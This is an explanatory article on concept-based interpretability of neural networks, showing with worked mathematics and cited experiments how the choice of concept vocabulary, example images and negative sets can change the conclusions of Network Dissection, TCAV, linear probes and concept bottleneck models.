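# How the choice of human-defined concepts shapes interpretability conclusions

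## What a concept-based explanation is and what people supply to it

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behavior in words people already use, such as "striped", "bed" or "noun". It is one of the main tools of interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make trained networks understandable. The network itself works only with numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel values, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and produces a score for each possible answer, such as "zebra", "horse" or "taxi". The intermediate numbers it computes for a given input are called activations. A single layer can produce thousands of them for one photograph, and nobody can tell from the raw values why "zebra" scored highest.

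The words in a concept-based explanation have to come from outside the network. A concept is a property that a person can name and recognise in an input; *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) defines it as an attribute of the data whose meaning a human sets. The concept vocabulary is the full list of concepts that an explanation may use. In the usual method, as described in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022), researchers take a trained network and a probe dataset, a set of images that people have labelled with concepts. This dataset usually differs from the network's training data. The researchers run the images through the network and look for links between the numbers it computes and the labels. In one of the paper's examples, a scene classifier labels a photograph "bedroom", and the explanation is a weighted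 sum of 37 concepts, with weights of +4.2 for "bed", −1.5 for "coffee-table" and, less obviously, +1.3 for "sky".

The older alternative is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced one prediction. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much people learn from such maps in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They trained classifiers on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, then removed the captions to see whether each network had relied on the object or the text. Fifty online workers looked at saliency maps for some of these networks and judged which had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a faithful map shows only where the important pixels are, not what about them mattered.

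People also need explanations in words for practical reasons. Skin-cancer classifiers can rely on skin markings or band-aids instead of lesions, and a hospital that wants to rule this out needs an explanation that uses concepts such as "band-aid". Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) report in *ICON decomposition* that biomedical researchers currently screen for such shortcuts with linear probes and concept activation vectors, two of the methods described below.

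### Four methods and one example

Suppose an analyst has a classifier that tells animals apart and wants to know what stripes have to do with its zebra score.

With Network Dissection, the method of Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, the analyst goes through the network one unit at a time. A unit here is a single filter in a convolutional layer. For every image it yields a coarse grid of activations, so one can see in which part of the picture its value is high. The analyst runs the whole probe dataset through the network and sets a threshold for the unit so that only 0.5% of its activations, over all images and all positions, exceed it. Then the analyst enlarges each grid to the size of its image and keeps the region above the threshold. Call that region $M_u(x)$ for unit $u$ and image $x$. The probe dataset also holds a mask $L_c(x)$, the region that shows concept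 $c$ according to the annotators. The score of the pair is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the two regions divided by the area they cover together, summed over images:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector for any concept on which it scores above 0.04, and if several concepts pass, it takes the name of the highest-scoring one. For example, a unit that scores 0.15 for "striped", 0.11 for "zebra" and 0.05 for "fence" is reported only as a "striped" detector.

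A cut-off of 0.04 is low. Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters how many units count as detectors but leaves the ranking of networks stable, which supports comparisons between networks more than it supports the name given to any one unit. They also have good evidence that the names reflect something in the network. When they randomly rotated the axes of one layer, which doesn't change the layer's power to classify, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If every direction in the layer were equally likely to match a concept, the number would have stayed about the same.

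In TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), Kim and colleagues define a concept with example pictures instead of masks. The analyst collects pictures of striped things (around 30 from an image search sufficed in one of their experiments) and a negative set of pictures without the concept, usually a random batch. The analyst runs both sets through the network, records the activations $a_l(x)$ at some layer $l$, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_{C,l}$, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Moving activations in this direction makes them more like those of the striped pictures.

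The second half of the method connects this direction to the zebra score. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network above layer $l$, which turns activations into the score for class $k$. For each zebra photograph the analyst computes how fast the score rises as the activations move a tiny distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV, a quantity known as the directional derivative:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(a_l(x) + \epsilon v_{C,l}) - h_{l,k}(a_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(a_l(x)) \cdot v_{C,l}$$

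The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs $X_k$ for which this number is positive:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{1}{N_k} \sum_{x \in X_k} \mathbf{1}\big[S_{C,k,l}(x) > 0\big]$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of inputs in the class, and the term in the sum is 1 when the derivative is positive and 0 otherwise. If the derivative is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the derivative's sign, so a tiny positive derivative in every photograph would give 1.0. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that stripes supply 90% of the evidence for "zebra".

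Any two sets of images, even random ones, yield a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random negative examples each time, and discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. Using this test on a widely used image classifier, they discarded a "dotted" CAV that had scored high for zebras at one layer. Of the remaining concepts, "striped" consistently ranked as the most important for the zebra class.

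The linear classifier inside TCAV is an instance of an older and simpler tool, the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fit a small classifier to the activations of one layer,

$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(W a_l(x) + b)$$

and train only $W$ and $b$, leaving the network as it is. They compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In their own experiments the probes predicted the answers the network was already learning to give; in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, probe error fell from 94% at the first block of layers to 31% at the last. Other researchers soon put human concepts in place of those answers. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the example of a network that judges whether a text is positive or negative, with a probe that tries to read each word's part of speech from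 the activations. In the zebra case the analyst would label photographs as striped or not and report how often the probe gets it right.

High probe accuracy shows that the information can be read from the network's activations, but it does not show whether the network's output depends on that information. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing. TCAV partly addresses it by taking the derivative of the output along a concept direction, but its result still applies only to that one direction, which was computed from images the analyst supplied.

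A concept bottleneck model (CBM) puts the concepts into the network from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build a model of the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input into one score per named concept and $f$ computes the answer from those scores alone. An animal classifier of this kind might first predict "striped", "hooves" and "mane", and then predict "zebra" from the three. There are three ways to train it. In an independent bottleneck, $f$ learns from the true concept labels; in a sequential one it learns from the predictions of an already finished $g$. A joint bottleneck trains both parts together on a weighted sum,

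$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{i,j}\big) \Big]$$

in which $L_Y$ penalises wrong answers, $L_{C_j}$ penalises wrong values of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count.

This design is attractive because a user can correct the concept scores. If a muddy zebra gets a low score for "striped", the user can set the score to "present" and $f$ recomputes the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee x-rays, where the model grades arthritis from 0 to 3 using concepts such as bone spurs. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The benefit depended on training. In a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, supplying the true values made the answers slightly worse, so that model's scores can no longer have represented exactly the concepts they were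 named after. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists several such failures, including leakage, in which concept scores carry information about the answer that the named concepts do not contain.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for bottleneck models, caps the number of concepts a user may correct. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises the score of every concept present in an image. Comparison with a control that shuffles the scores among concepts shows that the gain in accuracy depends on the correct pairing. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) examines Steerling, a language model that uses the same approach, and finds that its predictions pass to a substantial degree through concepts that people supervised.

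### What a person has to decide

All four methods take in human decisions before they give anything back.

| Method | What a person supplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | A vocabulary, and images with a mask for each concept | A name for each unit that passes the cut-off |
| TCAV | Example images of the concept, a negative set, a class, a layer | A share between 0 and 1 |
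| Linear probe | Inputs with a label for the concept, a layer, a type of probe | An accuracy |
| Concept bottleneck model | A vocabulary, and a value for each concept on each training example | Concept scores and an answer |

People first choose a vocabulary of concepts, and they often narrow it for reasons unrelated to the network. Radiologists had assessed the knee x-rays for 18 features besides the overall grade, and Koh and colleagues kept ten. They dropped the other eight, including all the features for cysts, because each was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. That left too few examples to learn from, and including these features made the grading worse. The decision is sensible, but it means no explanation from this model can mention a cyst.

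People also choose the vocabulary's granularity, meaning how finely it divides things. Broden, the standard image vocabulary, has eleven colour names in total, while CUB, the standard bird vocabulary, has fifteen for the belly alone. An analyst who studies stripes has to decide whether pinstripes, tiger stripes and the bars of a fence are one concept or three.

Example images show more than the concept they are labelled with. Kim and colleagues made a CAV from pictures of "CEO" and used it to sort photographs of stripes. The three closest to the CAV were all pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties CEOs wear. The researchers recommend such sorting to expose bias in the examples. Nicolson and colleagues point out that a CAV takes its name from its probe dataset, and that using this name assumes the direction encodes nothing else. Two concepts are entangled when the direction for one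 also encodes information about the other.

The negative set also shapes the result. A vector for "striped" trained against random photographs may separate patterned surfaces from everything else. For many of their own experiments, Kim and colleagues used a relative version, in which the negatives for "striped" are pictures of dots and meshes. The resulting vector is also called "striped", but it captures a narrower distinction, between stripes and other patterns.

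Finally, people supply labels and masks, which contain judgements that are easy to overlook. Broden has pixel-by-pixel masks for most concepts, but a texture label such as "striped" covers the entire image, so a unit that picks out only the striped part of a picture gets a lower IoU for "striped". In the knee study, radiologists had graded most features only for patients with signs of arthritis in at least one knee. For everyone else, the researchers entered zero, assuming the ungraded features were absent.

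### Broden and CUB

Few analysts build a concept vocabulary from scratch. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, researchers have chosen probe datasets almost entirely based on which ones already have concept labels, and two of these datasets dominate.

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, for Network Dissection by merging five existing collections: ADE, OpenSurfaces, Pascal-Context, Pascal-Part and the Describable Textures Dataset. Its vocabulary has 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives a total of 1,197 concepts, which is less than the sum of the categories, presumably because some words belong to more than one.

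To make the five collections fit together, the builders reduced every label to an English word. They merged synonyms and ignored positional terms such as "left" and "top". They also blocked 29 synonyms as too general, for example "machine" for "car", and left out any label with fewer than ten images. A black pixel that one source had marked "left front cat leg" therefore carries the labels "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden, and no unit can be labelled "front leg of a cat". Coverage is uneven. Scene labels average 38 images each and textures 140, while colours average more than 59,000 because an automatic procedure named the colour of every pixel.

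Concept bottleneck models are usually tested on the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and describe them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took the concepts from an online bird identification tool. The concepts form 28 groups, such as belly colour or beak shape, which break down into 312 yes-or-no attributes. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, labelled the photographs. Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels are more open to error and personal judgement than species names.

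Koh and colleagues saw the effect when they used the data. Each label came from a single worker, usually not a bird expert, and where some workers saw a red belly, others chose "rufous", a reddish brown. Koh and colleagues settled such disagreements by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", they applied it to all crows. They then kept only attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112 of the 312. The vote removes a lot of noise but, as they acknowledge, it also erases real differences between males and females or between young and adult birds.

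### Why designers let users choose

None of this is an oversight. The designers of these methods wanted people to supply the concepts, and they had good reasons.

One goal of Kim and colleagues was to let users with little knowledge of machine learning test any concept, such as gender, on a trained network without retraining it, even if the network's builders had never considered that concept. In a standard classifier, they found that a "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", although gender was not among the labels the network had learned.

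For the TCAV paper, a medical expert also looked at a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. TCAV gave a certain type of aneurysm a high score for the mild grade, although doctors associate it with a more severe grade, and the network often graded mild cases too high. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less weight, which she could not have concluded from a heat map or a list of unit numbers.

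Koh and colleagues add an argument from professional practice. Radiologists already define arthritis by bone spurs and narrowed joints, so the right vocabulary exists before anyone trains a network. They also found that such concepts are hard to recover from a network trained without them. Linear probes on an ordinary bird classifier got 9% of the concept values wrong, against 3% for a bottleneck model. They conclude that it helps to train with the concepts practitioners will want, if these are known in advance. For language models, *LIBERTy* (2026) adds that a handful of concepts is easier to take in than an importance score for each word of a long text.

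Analysts who choose their own concepts have had to label example images, but newer methods reduce that work. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, make concept vectors from sentences. They feed captions that mention the concept to CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, and translate between that space and the activations of the network under study. An analyst can then type in a vocabulary without labelling any images. Other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, need no list of concepts because they learn a dictionary of items from the activations, but someone must still decide what to call each item.

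A user who picks the words also limits the possible answers. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly, however clear that concept would be to a person. Their check with human raters supports this. For units that people found interpretable in the first layer of one network, raters accepted 82% of the descriptions written by people and only 37% of those from Network Dissection. Broden's colours and textures matched a minority of these units well. In the last convolutional layer, where objects and parts are more common, the figures were 91% and 71%. A unit can also get a poor label even when better words are on the list. Zhou and colleagues show a unit that raters called a detector of "windows" but the algorithm labelled "chequered".

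Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of the network, the network's training data, the probe and the probing dataset. The analyst supplies the last two, and a single accuracy figure does not separate their effect from the network's. The same is true of a unit's name, a TCAV score or a corrected bottleneck. The evidence has to show when such a conclusion describes the network, so that another reasonable list of concepts would also have led to it, and when it reflects the particular list used.

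## The mathematics of why concept choice changes the answer

Two careful analysts can explain the same network differently because they started with different concepts, even when every label is correct and the data are unlimited. Small worked examples are enough to show why.

### A missing concept

Consider a scene classifier whose "bedroom" score depends only on beds. Let $b$ measure how strongly a photograph shows a bed and $l$ how strongly it shows a lamp. Both are standardised, meaning rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The score is $y = 2b$. Rooms with beds often have lamps too, and the correlation between $b$ and $l$ is 0.6.

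An analyst who cannot see this formula explains the score as a weighted sum of concepts and finds the weights by linear regression. If the vocabulary contains both concepts, the regression gives 2 for "bed" and 0 for "lamp", because these weights reproduce the score exactly. If the vocabulary contains only "lamp", the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(l, y)}{\mathrm{Var}(l)} = \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(l, b)}{1} = 2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$$

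A photograph whose "lamp" value is one standard deviation higher has, on average, a "bed" value 0.6 standard deviations higher, which adds 1.2 to the score. "Lamp" now looks important, although removing every lamp would leave the score unchanged.

The same steps work for any number of concepts. Put the concepts in the vocabulary into a vector $c_o$ and the missing ones into $c_u$, all with an average of 0, and suppose the score is

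$$y = \beta_o^\top c_o + \beta_u^\top c_u + e$$

where $e$ is a remainder uncorrelated with $c_o$. Write $\Sigma_{oo}$ for the covariances among the included concepts and $\Sigma_{ou}$ for those between included and missing ones. Regression on the included concepts alone gives the weights $w = \Sigma_{oo}^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(c_o, y)$. Substituting the formula for $y$ turns the covariance into $\Sigma_{oo}\beta_o + \Sigma_{ou}\beta_u$, so

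$$w = \beta_o + \Sigma_{oo}^{-1}\Sigma_{ou}\,\beta_u$$

Each included concept's fitted weight is its own weight plus part of the weight of every missing concept it helps to predict. Statisticians call the added part omitted variable bias. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, explains that this bias occurs when the missing variable has a non-zero coefficient and correlates with a variable in the regression.

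Now add a third concept, "pillow", with a correlation of 0.8 with "bed" and 0.48 with "lamp". The score is still $2b$.

| Vocabulary | Weight of "bed" | Weight of "lamp" | Weight of "pillow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| bed, lamp, pillow | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | – | 1.2 | – |
| lamp, pillow | – | 0.56 | 1.33 |

The sign of a weight can change too. If the score were $2b - l$, so that lamps counted against "bedroom", a regression on "lamp" alone would give it a weight of $-1 + 1.2 = 0.2$.

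More photographs don't help, because the regression converges to 1.2 as the data grow. *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) addresses a related problem, hidden factors that influence both the input and its concept labels. In the paper's simulation, the resulting error also did not disappear as the sample grew. Bahadori and Heckerman remove it by replacing each concept label with the value predicted from the class. This works only if the hidden factor is unrelated to the class, so it can't correct for a missing "bed" concept in a bedroom classifier.

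The value 1.2 is correct as a prediction, since photographs with more lamp do get higher scores, but wrong as an estimate of what would happen if someone removed the lamp. The physics education primer also warns that the word "bias" can suggest that adding variables is always better. Suppose a network rates photographs of metal bars as dangerous based on their colour, and heat causes the colour. A regression on both temperature and colour gives temperature a weight of zero, so an analyst who wants the total effect of heating the bar should leave colour out.

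*MCCE* (Gao and Chen, 2024) applies the missing-concept argument to explanations of language models. It assumes that a weighted sum of some complete list of concepts would explain the model's output perfectly, and tests the effect of leaving some out. It uses restaurant reviews labelled for food, service, noise and ambiance. Human editors had rewritten many of the reviews to change one of these aspects, so the study could compare estimated effects with actual changes in the model's output. For the language model BERT, a plain regression on the remaining concepts had an average error of 1.10 with one concept missing and 1.29 with two missing.

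Their remedy is to add "pseudo-concepts", variables computed from the text that are uncorrelated with the labelled concepts. This brought the errors down to 0.99 and 1.02. The lamp example suggests caution about the reason. The part of "bed" that is uncorrelated with "lamp" is $b - 0.6l$, and

$$2b = 1.2\,l + 2\,(b - 0.6\,l)$$

Adding this pseudo-concept to the regression makes the fit perfect but leaves the weight of "lamp" at 1.2, because adding a variable uncorrelated with the existing ones never changes their weights in a least-squares fit. A high completeness score, which measures how much of a model's performance the concepts recover, therefore does not guarantee that each weight is right. The lower errors probably come from the closer fit itself, because Gao and Chen estimate an effect by subtracting the model's actual output from their own prediction.

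### A different negative set

TCAV has a similar problem with its example images, even though it doesn't estimate regression weights for a list of concepts. For example, a layer might have only two activations, one that rises with stripes and one that rises when the scene is outdoors. If the analyst's striped pictures are mostly zebras on grassland, their activations could average $(1, 1)$.

The CAV can be computed as the difference between the average of the striped images and the average of the negative set, $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, without training a classifier. Two analysts want to know how stripes affect the class "horse", but they choose different negative sets, neither with any stripes. One uses indoor photographs, which average $(0, 0)$, and the other outdoor photographs, which average $(0, 1)$. The network's horse score rises steeply outdoors and falls slightly with stripes, so its gradient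 is $g = (-0.2, 1)$.

| Negative set | CAV for "striped" | Derivative $g \cdot v$ | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor, $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $-0.2 + 1 = 0.8$ | 1 |
| Outdoor, $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $-0.2$ | 0 |

The scores are exactly 1 and 0 because the example assumes that the network is linear above this layer, which gives every horse photograph the same gradient. One analyst concludes that stripes count towards "horse" in every photograph, and the other that they always count against it. The outdoor negatives give the better answer here because they cancel the outdoor setting and leave only the stripes. In a real layer no axis is labelled "outdoors", so neither analyst could tell from the activations which negatives were better.

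If outdoor photographs make up a share $p$ of a mixed negative set, the CAV is $(1, 1-p)$ and the derivative is $0.8 - p$. The TCAV score stays at 1 until outdoor photographs make up 80% of the negatives, then drops to 0.

Real CAVs vary from run to run, but the difference of means is a fair approximation of their average. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the expected value of such a CAV is the concept mean minus the non-concept mean. They also show that ridge regression, a common linear method that penalises large weights, gives nearly the same direction when the penalty is strong. They call the choice of non-concept images "rather arbitrary" and show the danger with an attack in which they manipulated a CAV at one layer of an image classifier to push the sensitivity scores of three classes towards signs chosen in advance. This is a worst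 case, and an honest analyst would be unlikely to produce such a vector by accident.

The significance test that Kim and colleagues run over many random negative sets does not detect the problem in the horse example. An analyst who draws every negative set from indoor photographs gets scores near 1 each time, while one who uses outdoor photographs gets scores near 0. Both results pass the test because both are far from 0.5.

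Using more negatives makes a CAV more precise, but the direction it approaches still depends on the pool they are drawn from. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the variance of a CAV shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random negatives, and confirms the pattern on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. The proof holds the concept examples and the pool of negatives fixed. If that pool is indoor images, a thousand negatives give a very precise estimate of $(1, 1)$, the direction for the indoor pool.

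Wenkmann and Garreau also found that TCAV scores can stay unstable even as the CAV converges, because the score depends only on the sign of each derivative. The horse example is an extreme case at $p = 0.8$, where the CAV approaches $(1, 0.2)$ and the derivative approaches zero. Small sampling differences then decide the derivative's sign, so the score can be 1 in one run and 0 in the next, however large $N$ is. They recommend averaging over many runs with a modest number of negatives in each. This stabilizes the score for a given pool but doesn't test whether the pool was a good choice.

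The difference of means leaves out something important about the classifiers that most analysts use. A classifier looks for the direction that best separates the two sets, and it will use any feature that helps. If the activations vary in the same way within both sets, with covariance $\Sigma$, the best separating direction is not $\mu^+ - \mu^-$ but

$$v = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

Suppose that within each set the two activations have equal variance and a correlation of −0.6. With outdoor negatives, the difference of means is still $(1, 0)$, but the classifier's direction is proportional to $(1, 0.6)$. The derivative along it is $-0.2 + 0.6 = 0.4$, and the TCAV score returns to 1. Matching the negatives to the striped images on outdoor setting is therefore not enough if the analyst trains an ordinary classifier.

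In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in trained networks. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and compared activations for the same image with and without the concept to get its true direction. On three datasets, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the classifier's weights at every convolutional layer, although the classifier separated the images better. This supports the simpler method, but the difference of means cancels a feature only if its average is the same in both sets. With indoor negatives, the averages for the outdoor setting differ, so it does not cancel.

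Sometimes the entanglement comes from the network's training data rather than the analyst's images. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on synthetic shapes in which only triangles could be red, then asked which concepts mattered for the class "striped triangles". TCAV gave "red" a high score, which it had not done for a network trained on evenly mixed colours and shapes. The label depended only on stripes and shape, and the network classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set correctly, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used colour. That inference is a little hasty, because red reliably indicated a triangle in this dataset and a network could have used it without making errors. Either way, the "red" score mixed the effects of colour and shape.

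### The person as an observer

These calculations assume that the meaning of "lamp" or "striped" is settled. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, add the person who reads the explanation to the mathematics. In their model, factors in the world, $G$, produce an input $X$, such as a photograph. A machine turns the input into an internal representation $M$, and the person observes the same input and turns it into a set of concepts $H$, their own vocabulary.

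This vocabulary need not match the factors that produced the photograph. Biological processes make an apple look ripe, but most people notice that it is red. Vocabularies also differ between people. The word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor and useless in one for the patient. On this view, a representation is interpretable only relative to a particular audience.

The variables $Z$ convey an explanation to a person. In a concept bottleneck model, $Z$ consists of the concept scores, and in a method such as TCAV, it consists of the concepts the analyst extracts from $M$. Communication works if the name of the person's concept keeps its meaning when applied to an element of $Z$.

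Marconato and colleagues describe this as a name transfer game. The person has a knob for each of their concepts and a display of the machine's variables. They turn the "size" knob, for example, and watch the display. If they can work out which variable responds and how, they can call it "size" too. The variables are aligned with the vocabulary when each one has the form

$$Z_j = \mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j\big)$$

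Here $\pi(j)$ is the one human concept matched to variable $j$, $N_j$ is independent noise, and $\mu_j$ is the function that links them. Alignment requires that changing any other concept leaves $Z_j$ unchanged as long as $\pi(j)$ stays fixed, and that increasing $\pi(j)$ always moves the average value of $Z_j$ in the same direction.

Marconato and colleagues prove that the first requirement alone is equivalent to disentanglement, which researchers have often treated as a sign of interpretability. Alignment is therefore the stricter standard. Suppose a variable is disentangled because it responds only to size, but it takes the values 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 as size goes through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A person watching the variable as size increases would have trouble recognising it as size or predicting its next value.

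In the horse example, we can measure "striped" by how far an image lies along the CAV. With indoor negatives, the vector is $(1, 1)$, so the measurement is the sum of the two activations. Turning an "outdoors" knob changes that sum, so the name "striped" does not transfer. It does transfer with outdoor negatives and the difference of means, because the vector is then $(1, 0)$.

Alignment does not solve the problem of the missing "bed" concept. Beds and lamps can be correlated in a set of photographs because people furnish bedrooms with both, even though a person could change one without changing the other. A lamp score can therefore be perfectly aligned with what people mean by "lamp" and still get a weight of 1.2 when "bed" is left out of the concept set. Marconato and colleagues distinguish alignment from faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches what the model does.

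Marconato and colleagues also prove that alignment prevents leakage. If scores for shape and size carry no information about position, no classifier can use them to predict a label that depends only on position. The theorem covers concepts that a person can change independently. The framework extends to concepts that influence each other, such as the temperature and colour of metal, and to groups of variables that together encode one thing, such as an object's position stored as an angle and a distance. For such groups, the person must be able to anticipate how the machine's variables will change. There is no formula for testing this, and Marconato and colleagues suggest user studies.

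The framework treats a vocabulary as a fixed set of variables, although people may use "striped" differently from one day to the next. It also assumes that noise is independent and that someone can change a concept in the input. This is easy with computer-generated shapes but hard with photographs, where moving a zebra indoors also changes the light and the background. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that alignment is not sufficient for understanding, because people can be inattentive or overloaded with information. Alignment also doesn't need to be perfect, since small differences in meaning rarely stop people from communicating. Concepts that never appear in an explanation don't need to be aligned.

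### What determines the size of the effect

The algebra proves that changing the concepts or examples can reverse a conclusion about an unchanged network. How often this happens depends on quantities that the worked examples assume. If "bed" and "lamp" had a correlation of 0.06 instead of 0.6, the lamp's false weight would be 0.12, which most analysts would ignore. If the horse score responded to outdoor scenes with a gradient of 0.1 instead of 1, the two derivatives would be −0.1 and −0.2, and both analysts would report a TCAV score of 0. Similarly, the effect of splitting a concept on an IoU score depends on how much of each image the new, smaller masks cover.

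In real networks, the change is also less abrupt than a jump from 1 to 0, because gradients differ from image to image and a change of negatives may reverse the sign for only some photographs. A layer with thousands of activations has many more features that could differ between two image sets, but the class score may respond to only a few of them.

The error from a missing concept is hard to calculate because it requires labels for that concept, and an analyst who had them could simply add the concept to the vocabulary. Alignment is also hard to measure. Marconato and colleagues discuss several measures but find none suited to concepts that influence each other. They also estimate that matching $\ell$ yes-or-no concepts to an unaligned representation could take up to $2^\ell$ labelled examples, which is more than a million for 20 concepts. With an aligned representation, the number grows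 only in proportion to $\ell$. An analyst can more easily measure how much the answer changes, for example by training CAVs for "striped" on two image collections and comparing their directions in the same network.

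## Experiments that swap the example images

Ramaswamy and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a scene classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on the Places365 dataset to assign each photograph to one of 365 kinds of scene. They explained the same network twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts, so either would be an ordinary choice.

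The simplest of their three methods was a regression. For each scene class, they predicted the network's answer from an image's concept labels, with a penalty that kept the number of concepts small. The concepts with the largest weights formed the explanation.

| Scene class | Explanation with ADE20k | Explanation with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
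| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Someone who saw only the ADE20k column would think the network recognises hockey arenas sensibly, while someone who saw only the Pascal column might report a serious fault. The "dog" in the corn field suggests that the difference comes from how often a concept appears in each dataset, since 12.0% of Pascal images contain a dog, compared with 0.5% of ADE20k images. The pictures also differ in ways the labels don't capture. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

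This swap changes the vocabulary along with the images. If Pascal has no label for "ice rink", the regression puts the weight on another concept, as with the missing "bed" concept. The table therefore can't show how much of the change comes from the images alone.

Network Dissection has the same limitation. 123 units passed the cut-off with both datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in the main text that 60 of these units received very different labels from the two datasets, but the full list in their appendix has 69. Unit 239 is labelled a "pool table" detector using ADE20k and a "horse" detector using Pascal. Unit 257 is labelled "tent" using one dataset, with an IoU of 0.042, barely above the cut-off of 0.04, and "bus" using the other, with an IoU of 0.279.

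Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such units respond to two things, and found that only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both names. The check can miss units that do, because IoU depends on how common a concept is. A unit's active region covers 0.5% of the total image area by construction. If horses covered only 0.02% of the image area in ADE20k, a unit that responded to every horse would score at most 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and fail the cut-off. A unit could therefore respond to both pool tables and horses and still get a low "horse" score on ADE20k.

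The comparison of CAVs is cleaner because the concept name stays the same. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset, using the last layer before the network's output, and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The average was 0.078 (0.087 in the accompanying table). The similarity was 0.267 for "ceiling", but only 0.006 for "bag" and −0.024 for "rock". For comparison, two random directions in the space of this layer's 512 activations typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

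Both sets of vectors classified held-out images from their own dataset well, so poor classifiers can't explain the result. The average AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, was 92.0% for the ADE20k vectors and 88.1% for the Pascal vectors.

### How different are two vectors with a low cosine?

Two vectors can have a low cosine and still sort images in nearly the same way. A layer's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and a classifier's weight in a direction that hardly varies makes little difference to its decisions. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

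$$\cos_\Sigma(v, w) = \frac{v^\top \Sigma w}{\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma v}\,\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

Probes for true and false statements were trained on several datasets, and each probe was tested on the other datasets. Ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, and the weighted version accounted for 98%.

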